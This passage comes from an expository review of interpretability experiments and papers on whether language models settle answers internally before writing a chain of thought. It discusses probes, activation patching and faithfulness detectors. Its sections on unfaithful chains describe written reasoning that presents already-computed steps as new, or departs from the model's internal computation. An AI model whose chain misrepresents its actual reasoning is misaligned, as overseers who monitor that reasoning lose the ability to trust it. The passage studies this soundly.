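Merin ran the tests on Qwen2.5-7B, using the problems from Kudo and colleagues. Standard probes applied before the chain of thought identified B 64 per cent of the time and A 32 per cent, somewhat more often than in the original study. The states at the end of B's equation and at the end of the prompt combined the two digits in some way. But the operation test was inconclusive at both places, because the states contained more information about the difference than about the sum even when the problem required the sum.

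Merin then had the model write a shorter chain, "b = 5, a = 6", which does not repeat the equations. Replacing the whole state at the end of B's equation changed the value that the model wrote for B in 96 per cent of cases. Replacing only the part that represented the copied digit also changed it in 96 per cent of cases, but replacing the part that represented B, with the copy removed, changed it in only 2 per cent. The state mattered because it contained a digit that the model had yet to add, so the first result does not show that the model had already computed B.

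When the model had to answer without a chain, it was right on 69 per cent of the problems. To find out whether it carried B forward from the equation to the answer, Merin used pairs of problems such as these:

- a = 1 + b, b = 4 + 1
- a = 3 + b, b = 2 + 1

Both problems have the answer 6, but B is 5 in the first and 3 in the second. Five tokens lie between B's equation and the token just before the answer. Merin replaced the states of these five tokens in the first problem, at every layer, with those from the second. If the tokens carried B's value, the first problem would become 1 + 3 and the model would answer 4. The model gave the predicted answer in 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of cases. Replacing the states of the digit that differed between the problems, here the 4, produced the predicted answer in 88 to 90 per cent of cases.

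So the model did not pass along only B. It seems to have read the digits again late in the forward pass, since they stopped affecting the answer only after layer 23 of 28. It might then have computed B followed by A, or used all three digits at once to look up the answer, as in a memorised table.

When both problems in a pair have the same answer, the test can't show whether the five tokens carried a finished answer, because both runs would carry the same one. Merin therefore repeated the test with pairs that had different answers. The model gave the other problem's answer in 8 per cent of cases, mostly because of the equals sign just before the answer. This is above zero but below the 10 per cent that Merin had required in advance, so the model may sometimes hold a weak early answer, or B together with *k*.

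These results are consistent with the model not working out B while reading the problem, and they are better evidence for this than unsuccessful probes. But the clearest results concern direct answers. When the model writes a chain, Merin's tests cannot determine whether it already holds B. The tests also covered only one of the nine models and one type of problem.

Merin also tested whether Ouro-1.4B, which runs its layers up to four times for each token, uses the repetitions as a hidden chain of thought. In one problem, Maya has 30 stickers, receives 30 more and uses 13, so the unstated intermediate result is 60. Just before the last digit of the answer, in problems that needed the sum, the sum explained 0.6 per cent of the remaining variation and the difference explained 0.4 per cent. In problems that needed the difference, the sum explained 0.1 per cent and the difference 0.8 per cent.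 This gives a *D*₊ of 0.2, a *D*₋ of 0.7 and an *I* of 0.45, which is about 0.64 of *N* (0.7). The result passes the test, but the trace of the intermediate result is tiny, and a model that had found the answer, 47, and added 13 back would give the same pattern. Replacing the trace changed the answer in about 4 per cent of cases, compared with 0.3 per cent for a random replacement, so it remains unclear whether Ouro uses the trace.

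### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of task. *Opening the Black Box* cites an analysis of 20 benchmarks in which chains of thought helped mainly with maths and symbolic logic, and much less with questions about knowledge or common sense. A model can often judge a sentence about sports in one forward pass, so it doesn't need to form its answer in the text. The arithmetic and competition maths problems are closer to cases where it does need to.

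Whether a task needs a chain of thought does not fully predict whether the answer can be read before the chain is written. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from its chain of the models Cox and colleagues tested, with accuracy rising from 65.4 to 89.6 per cent, yet its answers were the most readable beforehand, with an AUC of 0.878. Gemma 2 2B had the lowest AUC, 0.688, and was right only about 62 per cent of the time with or without a chain, so it may have had no firm answer at any stage.

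The number of possible answers also affects how to interpret a probe's accuracy. When there are only two, a slight leaning toward one can predict the final answer well if the written reasoning usually confirms it. For example, a person who thinks a sentence sounds wrong and then checks who Mbappe is has a leaning before the check but not yet a conclusion. A probe needs much more specific information to identify B among the single digits, and even then a good score may reflect the digits in the question.

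An internal state before the chain may therefore contain a leaning toward one answer, a copy of something in the prompt, or a result the model has computed. The probes for yes-or-no questions and tool calls probably detect leanings, or the considerations behind them. Haiku's 4 was a copy, and so was most of what mattered at the end of B's equation. The country in the question about capitals was a computed result, which the model had retrieved and then used. Only a computed result would mean that the model had already carried out steps that its chain then presents as new.

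### Whether the reasoning is mainly latent

*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, October 2026) used the Jacobian lens to express a model's internal states as words it was disposed to produce, and compared these with the words it wrote in each part of the chain of thought. On questions about common misconceptions, the two sets of words changed in more similar ways within chains that a benchmark labels faithful than within those it labels unfaithful, especially near the end.

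A classifier based on the internal states was right about 74 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 65 per cent for the best alternative methods and 50 per cent for guessing. In unfaithful chains, words related to the question's content faded early from the internal states, and words for explaining and reporting replaced them. But the researchers represented the text by how often each word occurred in each part of the chain. Within one part, "Texas, so Austin" and "Austin, so Texas" would have the same representation, so the comparison can't show whether the steps occurred in the order the model wrote them.

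Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, tested whether a direct answer and the same answer after a written chain of thought depend on the same internal features. In five models, removing the features active in both cases lowered the probability of the direct answer, while removing the same number of other features had almost no effect. Some of the important features did not correspond to anything in the chain. The overlap does not show when the answer formed, because a model could use the same features to reach the answer in a single pass or over many sentences.

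Wang (2026) goes further in a position paper, *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, arguing that reasoning happens mainly in the sequence of a model's internal states and that the text gives only a partial view of it. He compares this with two rival explanations, that the reasoning is in the words and that a chain of thought helps simply because it gives the model more computation. As evidence for his view, he cites studies in which internal states indicated, before the text did, whether an answer would be right, and others in which researchers improved a model's reasoning by adjusting a few internal features. He also cites models trained to reason in vectors instead of words.

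The evidence is weaker than the title of Wang's paper suggests. Some models have been trained to reason in vectors, which shows that such reasoning is possible but not that ordinary models do it while they write. An answer detected early may be a leaning or a copy, and Wang treats results from probes alone as only suggestive. There is also evidence for both rival views. Wang reports that on some tasks meaningless filler tokens preserve much of the benefit of a chain of thought, as the extra-computation view predicts, although Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from rows of dots. He also accepts that the text can be an essential part of reasoning when a task requires explicit intermediate steps.

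That last concession applies to many cases. When a calculation is too long for one forward pass, later internal states must depend on text the model has already written, so an equation like "B = 5" is both a report of the computation and a part of it. It then makes little sense to ask whether the reasoning is in the states or in the words.

Wang presents his view as a default assumption for researchers, not as true of every task. He says it would count against his view if researchers gave a model the same amount of computation in each condition and repeatedly found that changing the meaning of a written step affected the answer more than a matching change to the model's internal states. He notes that few existing experiments hold the amount of computation fixed across conditions.
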